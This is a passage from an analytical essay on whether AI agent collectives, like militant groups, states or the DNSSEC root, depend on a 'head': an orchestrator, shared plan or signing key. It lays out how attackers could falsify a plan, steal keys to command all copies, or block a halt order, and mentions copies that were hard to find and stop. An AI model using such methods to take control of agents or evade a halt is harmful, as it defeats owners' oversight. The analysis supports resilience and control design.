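Here h₀(t) is the rate at which groups that have lasted t years normally end, and x changes from 0 to 1 when a group loses its leader. That loss multiplies the rate by exp(β), which Price estimated at 3.6 to 6.7, depending on whether he let the effect last one year, two years or indefinitely. He controlled for other influences, including allies, rivals, ideology and the wealth of the state fighting the group.

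The effect was much larger for young groups. A group that lost its leader in its first year was almost nine times more likely to end. The estimate falls to about four times after ten years and two after twenty. Price writes that by twenty years there may be no effect.

Incompetence may cause some groups both to lose their leaders and to collapse. Price therefore looked at groups whose leaders had died of illness or in accidents. These groups were also 2.5 times as likely to end, but he had only a handful of such cases and the result was statistically weak.

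Johnston's method handles this worry better, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill. If chance decides which attempts succeed, the groups whose leaders escaped show roughly what would have happened to the other groups if their leaders had escaped too. Johnston compared the two sets of cases as they were a year earlier and found only one possible difference, in the country's population. A successful attempt made the government 32 percentage points more likely to win that year. Failed attempts seemed to make little difference either way.

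Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, praised both articles but wasn't persuaded that they settled the matter. She objected that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused its end. This is a fair point about Price's longest estimate, but he also found an effect when he counted only the year of the removal. She also objected that Johnston's main comparison leaves out groups that nobody had targeted. He had partly answered this by matching years that contained an attempt with similar years that didn't, and the results barely changed. She added that his data stop in 2003 and so leave out many later removals that didn't destroy the group.

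Johnston studied insurgents, who need not attack civilians, while Jordan and Price studied terrorist groups. Johnston found that removing leaders may have more effect in older campaigns, but Jordan and Price found that it has less effect on older groups. Jordan suspects that the findings differ partly because Johnston put all campaigns over ten years old into one category.

Johnston's evidence that removing a leader has some effect within the year is the most convincing of the three. About 9 per cent of the campaigns he studied ended in an average year, and removing a leader raised the chance of ending by 27 points, which still leaves most of them running. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Most of those leaders therefore fail the test for a head, if the function being tested is keeping the group alive for two years.

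These findings are hard to apply to AI. Price argues that removing leaders works only if they matter to the group and are hard to replace. He thinks terrorist leaders usually meet both conditions, because their groups are violent, secretive and dependent on shared values, and so rely heavily on one person's charisma and private knowledge. Jordan replies that many such groups have a bureaucracy. Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets* summarises her later book, in which she studies more than 1,000 removals from 180 groups and concludes that bureaucracy, popular support and ideology all help a group survive them.

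Copies with written instructions look more like Jordan's bureaucrats than Price's disciples. They don't need a charismatic leader to recruit them or keep up their morale, so losing a human principal would probably disrupt their daily work less than these studies suggest. But while militants can choose a new leader, copies that chose their own new principal would have stopped working for the rightful one. They may have to wait for humans to settle who the new principal is, however long that takes.

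### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

States are a closer comparison in this respect, because they have rules for filling the leader's office. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and an American and Israeli operation killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February. The Al Habtoor Research Centre presents both operations as triumphs of AI targeting, with figures so exact that they're hard to believe. What happened afterwards is more useful here than the targeting.

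In Venezuela, Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took the oath as acting president two days after Maduro's capture. The armed forces backed her, and her government negotiated with Washington instead of fighting on. On the day she took office, Maduro told a court in New York that he was still president. He could not give orders, but a detained leader with a working phone and loyal officers could have caused confusion.

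Iran fired missiles at Israel and American bases within hours of the attack that killed Khamenei. A council of three took over his duties the next day, and the clerics who choose the supreme leader picked his son Mojtaba just over a week later. Iran kept fighting for weeks, until a ceasefire in April.

Iran launched missiles before anyone had replaced Khamenei, so he was not a head for immediate retaliation. Iran and Venezuela both filled the top office quickly but then behaved very differently, and two cases can't show why. Venezuela faced a raid, while Iran faced a much larger war that it had spent years preparing for.

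The raid on Venezuela suggests that an attacker can benefit when the rest of the chain of command survives. The United States wanted a government that would make concessions, so it needed someone in Caracas whom officials and soldiers would still obey. Concessions might have been harder to get if the raid had left nobody in charge.

### Could AI make killing leaders pointless?

Six weeks before Khamenei's death, Wu (2026) argued in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters* that AI could make killing leaders useless for preventing retaliation. The argument is theoretical and uses no data. Wu reasons that a state that strikes first wants to reduce the probability, scale or certainty of retaliation, and that wrecking missiles, power stations or radio links achieves this only if the damage affects somebody's decision to retaliate. But leaders can make that decision before any crisis, by setting the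 conditions for retaliation and leaving AI to carry it out. Killing them would then not affect the retaliation, a condition Wu calls "decapitation irrelevance".

Wu assumes that the victim can hurt the attacker badly, that it has committed itself in advance so that retaliation doesn't wait for one leader's approval, and that the attacker can't confirm it has destroyed everything that could hit back.

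The assumption about confirmation fits a distributed AI actor well. Even OpenAI had trouble finding every running version of the July model, and an outside attacker would know much less about where to look. But the rightful owner has the same difficulty, because it can't be sure an order to stop has reached every copy.

An advance commitment deters attackers only if they know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and an American planner who had never heard of it couldn't have taken it into account. But announcing such a system tells opponents which conditions to avoid or fake.

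Wu also claims that no other target can substitute for the leaders, which seems too strong. A strike that destroys 90 of 100 missiles reduces the scale of retaliation even if the remaining ten launch automatically. Wu accepts that destroying the whole retaliatory system would work in principle, but replies that an attacker could rarely be confident of having done it. That uncertainty should worry an attacker who can't tolerate any retaliation, but it's less of a problem for one who would accept ten missiles instead of a hundred.

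Iran is a partial test of Wu's argument. Killing the leader didn't prevent retaliation, as Wu would expect, although there is no sign that Iran had handed retaliation over to AI. But the United States and Israel attacked anyway, so they either expected to limit the retaliation by other means or wanted something else. Wu's argument doesn't cover an attacker who mainly wants a different government to deal with.

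Even where Wu is right about retaliation, killing the leaders can remove everyone who could revise or stop the orders. Someone may need to do so if the people who set the conditions made a mistake, a sensor fails, or the attacker offers to surrender. Wu calls faith in human correction a fallacy, arguing that people in a crisis mostly follow procedures written long before, and that the possibility of a last-minute change of mind tempts opponents to bluff and threaten. Wu also expects designers to set the conditions for retaliation cautiously because nobody could easily interrupt it.

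The claim that people would only follow procedure may understate what they can do. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a computer's report of five American missiles was a false alarm. Wu's reply works best for a single blow that has to come within minutes. Copies attacking an opponent's computer networks might run for months, and their instructions would fit the situation less well each week. People would have time to deliberate, so the claim is much weaker in that case.

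Wu has a point that keeping a human who can stop the orders creates a vulnerability. If the freight company's deputy can halt the copies, an attacker can find the deputy and force a halt. The company could require three people in different cities to agree, but then an attacker who wanted to prevent a halt would only have to kill one of them. The choice is fairly easy for the freight company, because it would lose only a few auctions in a false halt, so any one of the three should be able to stop the bidding. A state that depends on the threat of retaliation could lose a war through a false halt, so it has much more reason to make stopping difficult.

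## Is the head the coordinating process, or the shared plan it works from?

The freight company's manager sets the goal and the budget, but the orchestrator normally assigns each of the 300 copies its next task. An attacker who can't reach the manager may therefore target the orchestrator instead. The company can start another orchestrator in about 30 seconds, but the new one can't do much until it has the old one's information. A lot therefore depends on where the plan was stored when the old one stopped.

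### One task, organised three ways

Suppose the company has to ship 90 containers from Osaka to Hamburg by Friday, and three shipping lines have some space.

In an arrangement with one orchestrator and several delegates, the orchestrator sends three copies to get quotes, one from each line. It compares the prices, decides to put 50 containers with the first line and 40 with the third, and tells two of the copies to book. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that delegates in this arrangement generally can't see the whole task. If the orchestrator dies just after the quotes arrive, each copy has one price and no record that the company needs 90 places, so all three keep running but none of them books anything.

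In a chain, the first copy collects the quotes, the second chooses between them and the third makes the booking. If the second copy dies, the first can keep collecting quotes, but they never reach the third. If the first copy dies after passing on its quotes, this order is unaffected.

A tree has more than one layer of managers, and no single agent in it holds the whole plan. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a tree for writing software, in which a parent agent talks only to two team leaders, and each leader divides its part among its own specialists. For the containers, one leader might arrange the ship and the other the trucks at each end. If the parent dies, both leaders can finish what it asked for, but nobody checks that the trucks will arrive on the right day. If the shipping leader dies, the parent can appoint another but can't tell it which quotes have come in, because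 the parent never saw them.

Copies of an agent can work without an orchestrator if they share a record of the work. The record might list three quotes to get and one booking to make for 50 containers. A copy claims a job by writing its name beside it, posts the result and looks for another job. Once all three quotes are there, any free copy can claim the booking. Losing one copy matters little, although the others won't take over its claimed job unless claims expire. Losing the record is worse, because two copies might then book the same containers.

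This idea is much older than language models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) traces it to Linda, a 1985 system in which programs left items in a shared space for other programs to pick up, without needing to know each other's names. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a recent example, in which 16 Claude agents worked on one shared collection of code and produced a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). According to gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026), the team had no orchestrator, and each agent claimed a job by putting a small file in a shared folder.

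### Why a hub survives accidents but not attacks

An orchestrator with 300 delegates is a hub, a member with far more connections than the others. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) shows why networks that depend on hubs can look robust until somebody attacks them.

"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The first had links placed at random, so most nodes had about four. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to connect to nodes that already had many links, so a few nodes became hubs. The researchers then removed nodes and measured how many links a message had to cross, on average, to travel between two remaining nodes.

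In the network with hubs, randomly removing 5 per cent of the nodes made no difference to this distance, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. In the more even network, the two kinds of removal had nearly the same effect. When the most-linked nodes were removed first, the network with hubs broke into fragments after losing about 18 per cent of its nodes, and the even one after losing about 28 per cent. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, randomly removing 2.5 per cent again had no effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the distance, and the network broke into fragments at about 3 per cent.

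This is because most nodes in such a network have few links, so an accident will usually hit one that doesn't matter much. If 15 of the freight company's 301 processes crash at random, the chance that the orchestrator is among them is about 5 per cent. An attacker who knows which process is the orchestrator only has to stop that one. A company could therefore get through years of ordinary crashes without learning whether it could survive an attack on its orchestrator.

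However, the nodes that Albert and colleagues removed never came back, so under the test for a head their replacement time was infinite, whereas the freight company's orchestrator can return in 30 seconds. Their method also counts only links, so if all 300 copies in a team of peers connect to one server that holds the list, that server is the hub, even if every copy has the same role.

An attacker also has to find the hub. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with an open leader, no leader, or a hidden orchestrator that edited the agents' messages. The workers saw these edits as automatic policy updates. Fukui searched the workers' writing for signs that they had noticed the orchestrator and found only false positives. So capturing a worker may not reveal that an orchestrator exists,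 though watching the network traffic still might.

Fukui also asked the groups to review a software specification with three planted errors. All three kinds of group, including the leaderless kind, found at least one error every time, so a coordinator is not a head for this task. But the task was too easy to show whether a leader would help with a harder one.

### An orchestrator that is missing and one that is wrong

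An orchestrator that stops running sends no more instructions, but one that is making errors or has been hijacked keeps sending them. Most of the experiments test the second case, although people often cite them as evidence that orchestrators are a single point of failure.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, built four systems in which GPT-4o, as the orchestrator, directed other agents, called executors, to search the web, write code, operate a browser or look up documents. They labelled each failure by hand as the orchestrator's mistake in planning or assigning work, or an executor's mistake in using a tool. On average, the orchestrator accounted for 67.7 per cent of the failures. Its share was highest, at 79 per cent, in the system that looked up documents.

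That figure may overstate the orchestrator's failures a little. Zhu and colleagues note that an orchestrator can often absorb an executor's error by rearranging the work, but this requires more reasoning and creates more chances for mistakes. Some failures they attributed to the orchestrator may therefore have started with an executor.

They also tested a range of models, mostly from 2025, as the orchestrator on 679 tasks with seven executors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed only 44 per cent of the tasks, even though it scored about 92 out of 100 at noticing and recovering from executors' errors. Newer models would presumably do better, but an orchestrator that catches its executors' errors is still a weak point if nothing checks its own work.

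To see how orchestrators fail, Zhu and colleagues measured how uncertain each one was about which executor to use next. If it gives executor i a probability pᵢ, the uncertainty is:

> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is zero when the orchestrator is sure of one executor, and about 2.8 when all seven seem equally suitable. They modelled its course over time as:

> H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

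The first term represents a search for the right executor that oscillates and then settles. The logarithm represents uncertainty rising slowly as text accumulates in the orchestrator's context, and H₀ is a starting level. The curve fits well, but it has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover only six steps, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

In a simpler and more informative comparison from the same work, the researchers replaced the executors' intermediate results with clean, correct ones, which reduced A from 3.16 to 0.49 and β from 0.47 to 0.16. The orchestrators were much steadier when they had a reliable record to work from. In the failed runs, the coordinating process kept running, but it commonly lost the plan by losing track of how far the task had got, and then looped or stopped too early.

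Long reasoning may make this worse. When Zhu and colleagues switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning, it used about 69 per cent less text and its success rate on individual steps rose from 25 to 30 per cent. They think the model's own reasoning had been crowding out information about the task. If so, a plan that exists only in an orchestrator's context can fade without any attack.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) deals with deliberate attacks on leaders. In the groups studied, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, they need another round and eventually another leader, so the delay grows almost in proportion to the number of bad leaders in a row. In Jo's leaderless alternative, several agents answer at once, others score all the answers, and the group takes the one with the best combined score. This took about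 221 seconds regardless of how many members were malicious.

Jo simulated the systems with leaders and assumed the worst case, in which every bad member gets its turn before any good one. If the group instead drew each leader at random and a third of its members were bad, it would waste only half a round on average. But the worst case is the right one for decapitation, because an attacker who can disable each new leader as it takes office can make the failed turns come first.

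A leader can also do harm by proposing a poor answer that is just good enough to win the vote. On 100 exam questions, the leaderless system got 71 right. Jo estimated that groups requiring a two-thirds vote would get 64, and groups requiring a simple majority would get 50. These estimates assume that the leader's answer always ranks well below the best one available, so they too are pessimistic. The leaderless system could still be attacked through its scorers. In one run with eight honest scorers, it still chose an honest answer after Jo added six dishonest scorers, but it chose the saboteur's answer after Jo added a seventh. An attacker would have to take over seven agents in that group instead of one.

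Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared structures in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, and their results seem at first to favour having a boss. The team took six existing systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging other models' answers.

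| Structure | Example | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Two debaters and a judge | 5.5 per cent |
| Flat | Two agents that revise work together | 10.5 per cent |
| Chain | Analyst, coder, tester | 23.7 per cent |

But the faulty agent in these tests was a worker, so the hierarchy still had a sound agent at the top. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchy did well because that agent saw several workers' versions of the same answer and could reject a bad one. Results were worse when they instead made the agent that assigns work faulty. In one system, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In another, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. These gaps are about seven or eight problems out of 164, so they are suggestive at most. They fit the idea that a hierarchy protects against faulty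 workers and depends more on the agent at the top.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between something missing and something false. It tested Claude models on calculations in which each step used the previous result, and introduced five kinds of fault, with 30 runs of each. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and always recovered. When an instruction was ambiguous, it recovered in 30 per cent of runs. When false information was put into its context, it never recovered, and retrying didn't help because the false information was still there.

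They repeated the test as a loan application and with two other Claude models, and false context still led to failure every time. The test is artificial, since each sum depends on the last one, so a wrong number is bound to spread. But it does separate two cases that the term "orchestrator failure" covers. A failed tool was obvious and the agent worked around it, whereas the agent had no sign that its context was wrong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) calls the general problem recovery mismatch, where a system responds to a failure with a remedy for some other cause. For example, restarting an orchestrator is the right remedy for a crash but won't correct a false plan.

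There is less evidence about orchestrators that simply vanish. The July incident is inconclusive because many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators. In *DRAMA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the loss of agents more cleanly in a simulated household. Each task had a ranked line of backup agents. Each backup watched for regular signals from the agent ahead of it and took over if they stopped. They report that only their system, among those they compared, reliably handled both the loss of agents and their return. But they removed the agents doing the tasks, while a central layer continued to assign the work and rank the backups.

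### Where is the plan when the orchestrator dies?

When an orchestrator crashes, a new one can resume the work if it can read the plan from a file on another machine. If the orchestrator kept the plan only in its context, the crash destroys the plan too.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, redesigned one of its products for this reason. A program called a harness runs around each model, sending it text and carrying out the actions it requests. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older design in which everything ran in one container, and "when the container dies, the run dies with it". In the newer design, a separate log records every model call, tool use and result. Anthropic says that because the log sits outside the harness, nothing inside the harness has to survive a crash. According to a summary of a company talk by AI Engineer (2026), a replacement can read the log,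 rebuild the context and carry on. Both accounts are the company's descriptions of its own product, and they give no figures for how quickly or how often recovery works.

Carlini's compiler project is perhaps better evidence, although he wasn't testing this. Its 16 agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 each. According to gu-log, a simple loop started each new session with the same file of instructions. The new session had none of the previous one's context, only the code and the claimed jobs in the shared folder. So the project continued even though its agents repeatedly lost their context. Nobody was trying to disrupt it, though, and the agents could presumably save their work before most sessions ended.

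We can roughly estimate how much time a saved plan would save the freight company. Suppose the orchestrator crashes on Wednesday, halfway through the week-long campaign. Its replacement handles one item at a time, taking 20 seconds to question a copy and 30 seconds to check a bid with a shipping line. With a saved plan, it only has to check the six bids that were unfinished when the old one crashed, while without one it has to ask all 300 copies what they were doing and check all 300 routes.

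| Step | Plan saved elsewhere | Plan only in the old context |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new orchestrator | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Read the saved plan | 2 minutes | – |
| Question the copies | – | 100 minutes |
| Check bids with shipping lines | 3 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Set priorities again | – | 30 minutes |
| Replacement time | 5.5 minutes | 280.5 minutes |

If an important bid is due in an hour, the orchestrator is a head only if the plan isn't saved. Whether or not the plan is saved, the orchestrator is a head for a ten-second auction but not for the whole week, though losing almost five hours could be expensive. So saving the plan changes the answer for any deadline between about five minutes and five hours.

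The orchestrator also has to save the plan often enough. If it places 20 bids an hour and saves once an hour, a crash will leave ten bids unrecorded on average. Checking those adds five minutes, which nearly doubles the replacement time.

The new orchestrator checks unfinished bids because the old one may have booked 50 containers and crashed before recording it, in which case repeating the bid could book another 50. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why this problem is worse for AI agents than for ordinary software. The usual way to recover is to run a failed task again, which is safe if the program does the same thing each time and repeating an action has no extra effect. Neither is true of an agent, which may choose a different shipping line on its second attempt. The paper proposes recording every model output and tool response, so that a replacement can reuse them up to the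 point of failure, and keeping a list of ways to compensate for actions that can't be undone. Whether an orchestrator can resume in the middle of a line of reasoning is still an open question.

All this suggests that the plan is usually a better target than the process, but the plan file isn't necessarily the head. If someone deletes the file while the orchestrator is still running with the plan in its context, the orchestrator may be able to write it out again in a minute or two. If the orchestrator stops and the file survives, a new orchestrator can read it. Losing only one is a nuisance, but losing both delays the work by almost five hours. The attacker therefore needs to destroy every usable copy of the plan, wherever it is.

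There may be fewer copies of the plan than one would expect, because sharing it costs money. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, gives the example of five agents that each receive a planning document of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at each of 50 steps. Together they process about two million tokens, most of them unchanged from the step before. Parakhin proposes telling agents when their copy is out of date and sending the new version only when they need it, which cut the cost by 84 to 95 per cent in simulations. But agents then no longer always have a recent copy of the whole plan. Some may have an old version or none at all, so the central store becomes more important.

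### Deleting, freezing or falsifying a plan

A deleted plan is easy to notice. When the copies look for it and find it missing, they can stop, ask for help or restore a backup. With a good backup, the company loses a few minutes. Text files are small, so the company could store the plan in ten places for almost nothing, and an attacker would have to find all ten.

A frozen plan no longer changes, but the copies can still read it. Nothing seems wrong until a copy books the first 50 containers. The plan still shows that job as open, so another copy books them again. It also shows money the company has already spent as available, so the copies overspend. Freezing the plan for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon might do no harm, but freezing it during an auction could be disastrous.

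Agents sometimes return to an old version of their task by accident. Parakhin cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues in which this happened in 2.8 per cent of 1,642 runs, after an agent lost part of its context. Parakhin's design limits how many steps an agent may take with an outdated copy of the plan. An agent that reaches the limit and can't get a newer version has to stop. It then has no plan instead of an outdated one, which is easier to deal with. But this works only if the store registers changes to the plan. If an attacker has frozen the store itself, it will report the old version as current to every agent. As a simple safeguard, the orchestrator could write the time into the plan every minute, so that agents can detect when the updates stop.

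Falsifying the plan is harder, since the attacker has to write to it and make the change believable, but it can do much more damage. Suppose an attacker marks the 50 containers as booked when nobody has booked them. Every copy reads the list correctly and leaves the job alone. The company may find out only on Friday, when it is too late to get space on another ship.

A missing plan causes a delay of roughly R, the time needed to replace it, while a false plan causes a delay of D + R, where D is the time until somebody notices. During D, the copies may spend money and make promises based on the false entry. Replacing the orchestrator doesn't shorten D, because the new one reads the same list. Backups don't help much either if the company copied the false entry into them. The mistaken belief that PHASEONE10841 passed on to its successor in July was a mild version of this problem.

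Language models may be especially easy to mislead in this way. In one case from Huang and colleagues, all six systems they tested could spot a bug in some code, but accepted the same code after someone added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. A false "booked" beside the containers would mislead them in much the same way.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well different programs could choose the right kind of action for a task. In ten of the cases, the task's labels were missing or misleading, but its written description was clear. A program that relied on the labels got all ten wrong, one that ignored the task and always gave the same answer got two right, and a model that read the description got all ten right. The zero isn't surprising, because Chen and colleagues designed these cases so that relying on the labels would fail. But the cases show how an agent can protect itself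 from a false plan by occasionally comparing the plan with the original task.

A second agent can do some of this checking. Huang and colleagues found that inserting errors into a three-agent programming system cut its score from 76.2 to 40.9. The score recovered to 73.8 when the researchers told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector to correct their messages. An inspector of the plan might work as well, but it could change the plan, so an attacker would want to capture it. It may also miss the same errors as the other agents, since Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses.

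Once someone has noticed a false entry, the best remedy is an earlier, unaltered version. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a trusted record to repair its work from, and found that most of the improvement came from having the record rather than from skill at detecting the error. A log that the copies can add to but not edit would preserve such a version, but the company would still have to work out which entry was the first false one.

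A missing plan can do more harm than a false one. If the attacker changes one route out of 300, the company may lose one shipment, whereas deleting the only copy of the plan could stop all 300 for hours. Large errors are also easier to notice. In some of Huang and colleagues' tests, putting more errors into each message improved performance, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. An attacker who wants to do lasting harm with a false plan therefore has to keep the changes fairly small.

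### Could the copies work out the plan again?

The collective might still survive losing every copy of the plan if its agents remember the task. The freight company's agents all run from the same weights, so given the same instructions, they will probably divide the work in similar ways. One of them could write a new plan that the others would find natural.

Copies can be so alike that it hinders them, as happened with Carlini's team of agents. According to Fanatical Futurist's *16 claude code agents built a new c compiler for 20000* (2026), all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug at the same time when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Carlini then used an existing compiler for most of the files and gave each agent a different selection of the rest, so that they ran into different bugs.

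Thinking alike can therefore be a problem when the copies need to do different things. If all 300 copies decide that the Osaka route is the most urgent, they will all work on it and leave 299 routes alone. Choosing at random would be better but still wasteful. If each copy picks one of the 300 routes at random, the chance that nobody picks a particular route is:

> (1 − 1/300)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 110 routes would have no copy watching them. But if the copies are numbered from 1 to 300, they can all arrive at the same rule, that each copy takes the route with its own number, and cover every route without exchanging a message. The company could also put this rule in their instructions in advance.

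The copies can't work out what has happened since the campaign began just by reasoning about the task. If a shipping line promised a discount on Tuesday, or someone has already booked 40 containers, they have to learn that from the shipping lines, the bank or each other's memories, much as the July agents had to rediscover what was on their first message board. Because the models' output is partly random, two copies may also reconstruct slightly different plans and each start following its own.

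So it makes sense to protect the record of commitments and results more carefully than the plan for dividing the work. In the worked example, the new orchestrator spent 250 of its 280 minutes finding out what had already happened and only 30 setting priorities.

A plan that is easy to reconstruct is also easier to predict. If the freight company uses a publicly available model, a competitor could give the same model a similar task and see which routes the model bids for first. The competitor could do this without stealing the plan, but it would have to guess the company's budget and instructions.

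## Are the signing keys the head?

An attacker needs only write access to falsify the freight company's plan. The company can make this harder by telling its copies to act only on entries it has signed, so the attacker also needs the signing key. But the key, a short number, then becomes a new target, because an attacker can use it to direct all 300 copies.

### How a signature carries authority

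A signed order works roughly like this:

1. The company's software generates a secret number and the public number that goes with it.
2. The company gives every copy the public number in advance, by a route that an attacker can't tamper with. (The July agents had no such route, so their signatures proved little about who had the right to give orders.)
3. To send an order, the software reduces the text to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines it with the secret number to make a signature.
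4. Each copy works out the fingerprint for itself and uses the public number to check that the signature fits. If anyone has changed a single character of the order, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key approved this exact text. It doesn't show whether that was the manager, a thief or another AI model, so the copies will follow whoever holds the key. It doesn't show when the order was signed either, so an attacker could record a genuine order to pay a deposit and send it again a week later. To prevent this, each order needs a serial number and an expiry date.

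If the company loses its only key, it can't issue new orders. If a thief copies the key, both the company and the thief can issue orders, and the agents can't tell from the signature who sent them. The thief's best first move is probably to order the agents to accept only a new key, which would shut the company out. To prevent this, the company can sign everyday orders with one key and keep another offline, which it uses only to approve key changes.

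Without the signing keys, the copies can still watch their routes, compare prices, talk to each other and finish jobs they have already received. They can also do whatever outsiders will accept without a signature, such as emailing a shipping line for a quote. Payments, budget changes and software updates stop at once. Other effects come later, for example when the company has to sign a renewal for its rented computers at the end of the month.

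An order to stop may need a signature too, in which case a company that loses its key can't halt its own copies of the agent. The company could sign a stop order in advance and lock it in a safe, but anyone who stole the order could then use it.

### Splitting a key among several holders

A company can avoid depending on one holder by splitting the key into n shares, so that any k of them are enough to sign. Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of five holders should be able to recover it. The company draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it. At x = 1 through 5, the points have heights 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. If three holders have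 to agree, the company uses a parabola instead. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

Signing remains possible as long as k shares survive. An attacker who wants to prevent it must therefore leave at most k − 1, and one who wants to forge an order must steal k:

> shares to destroy = n − k + 1
>
> shares to steal = k

The number of shares needed to forge a signature and the number that must be lost to block signing always add up to n + 1, where n is the number of holders. For a fixed n, raising the first number by one therefore lowers the second by one. The table compares three ways to split a key among five holders. Its last two columns assume that each share has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in one kind of attack, or stolen in another, independently of the other shares.

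| Scheme | Destroy to block signing | Steal to forge an order | Chance of a block | Chance of a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |

A single key would have a 10 per cent chance of being stolen and the same chance of being destroyed. The 3-of-5 scheme is much safer than one key on both counts, while 2-of-5 is only slightly better against theft and 4-of-5 only slightly better against destruction. Adding holders can reduce both risks. A 4-of-7 scheme fails only if four shares are stolen or four are destroyed, but the company has to reach four people whenever it wants to sign something.

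The percentages are too optimistic if the shares can fail together. One intruder might steal all five shares if they are on servers at the same cloud host. Five copies of one model would also be poor holders, because a message that tricks one copy into signing will probably trick the others. Shamir's scheme also requires the holders to combine their shares to sign, so the whole key briefly exists on one machine. Newer methods let each holder contribute part of a signature without assembling the key.

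The company can set a different k for different actions. It could require four holders to approve a large payment, where forgery is the main worry, and two to order a halt, where delay would be worse than forgery.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a resolver (a server that looks up names for its users) can detect forged answers. The root's signature authenticates the keys of .com, and .com's signature authenticates the keys of example.com. Resolvers trust the one root key at the top of this chain because someone has installed its public half in them.

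Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the root key under a contract with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the root key signs a set of keys that includes one belonging to Verisign, an American company, and Verisign's key signs the everyday data. The root key can therefore stay in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California, except during occasional signing ceremonies.

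Activating one of these devices takes three of seven "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from organisations unconnected with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each officer keeps the key to an on-site safe deposit box containing smart cards for the device, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. A separate group holds cards that can decrypt a backup of the root key after a catastrophe. Five of that group's seven members are needed, according to BTW Media's *dnssec key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

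By the formula, an attacker would have to remove five officers to prevent a normal ceremony, or three backup holders to prevent a recovery. But if the officers can't attend and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the event and drill open the boxes. Signing could therefore continue even if all seven officers disappeared, so they are not its head. Drilling also means the officers can't physically prevent the operator from using the key without them. They protect against misuse partly because bypassing them would be hard to hide.

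Routine replacement of the key is slow. PTI generated the present key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, but didn't start signing with it until 11 October 2026. A resolver that updates itself will trust a new key only after seeing it signed by the old one for 30 days. Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report such data had adopted the new key. The change went ahead on schedule, though ICANN received reports that it had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

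The old key remains valid until its revocation, which IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules for 11 January 2027. Until then, a thief could use either key to deceive a resolver that trusts both.

If PTI lost every device and backup, nothing would break that day. PTI would discover the loss by the next ceremony at the latest, when the root would still have signatures for at least 33 days. The emergency plan allows 48 hours to produce a new key and requires at least 30 days' notice before it comes into use. In the terms of the test for a head, R is about 32 days and W may be only 33, which would leave one day to spare. R also assumes that the people who run resolvers install the new key in time. They would have to do this by hand, because the lost key couldn't be used to authenticate its replacement. Any resolver without the new key would stop working, and the root key would count as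 a head for that resolver's users.

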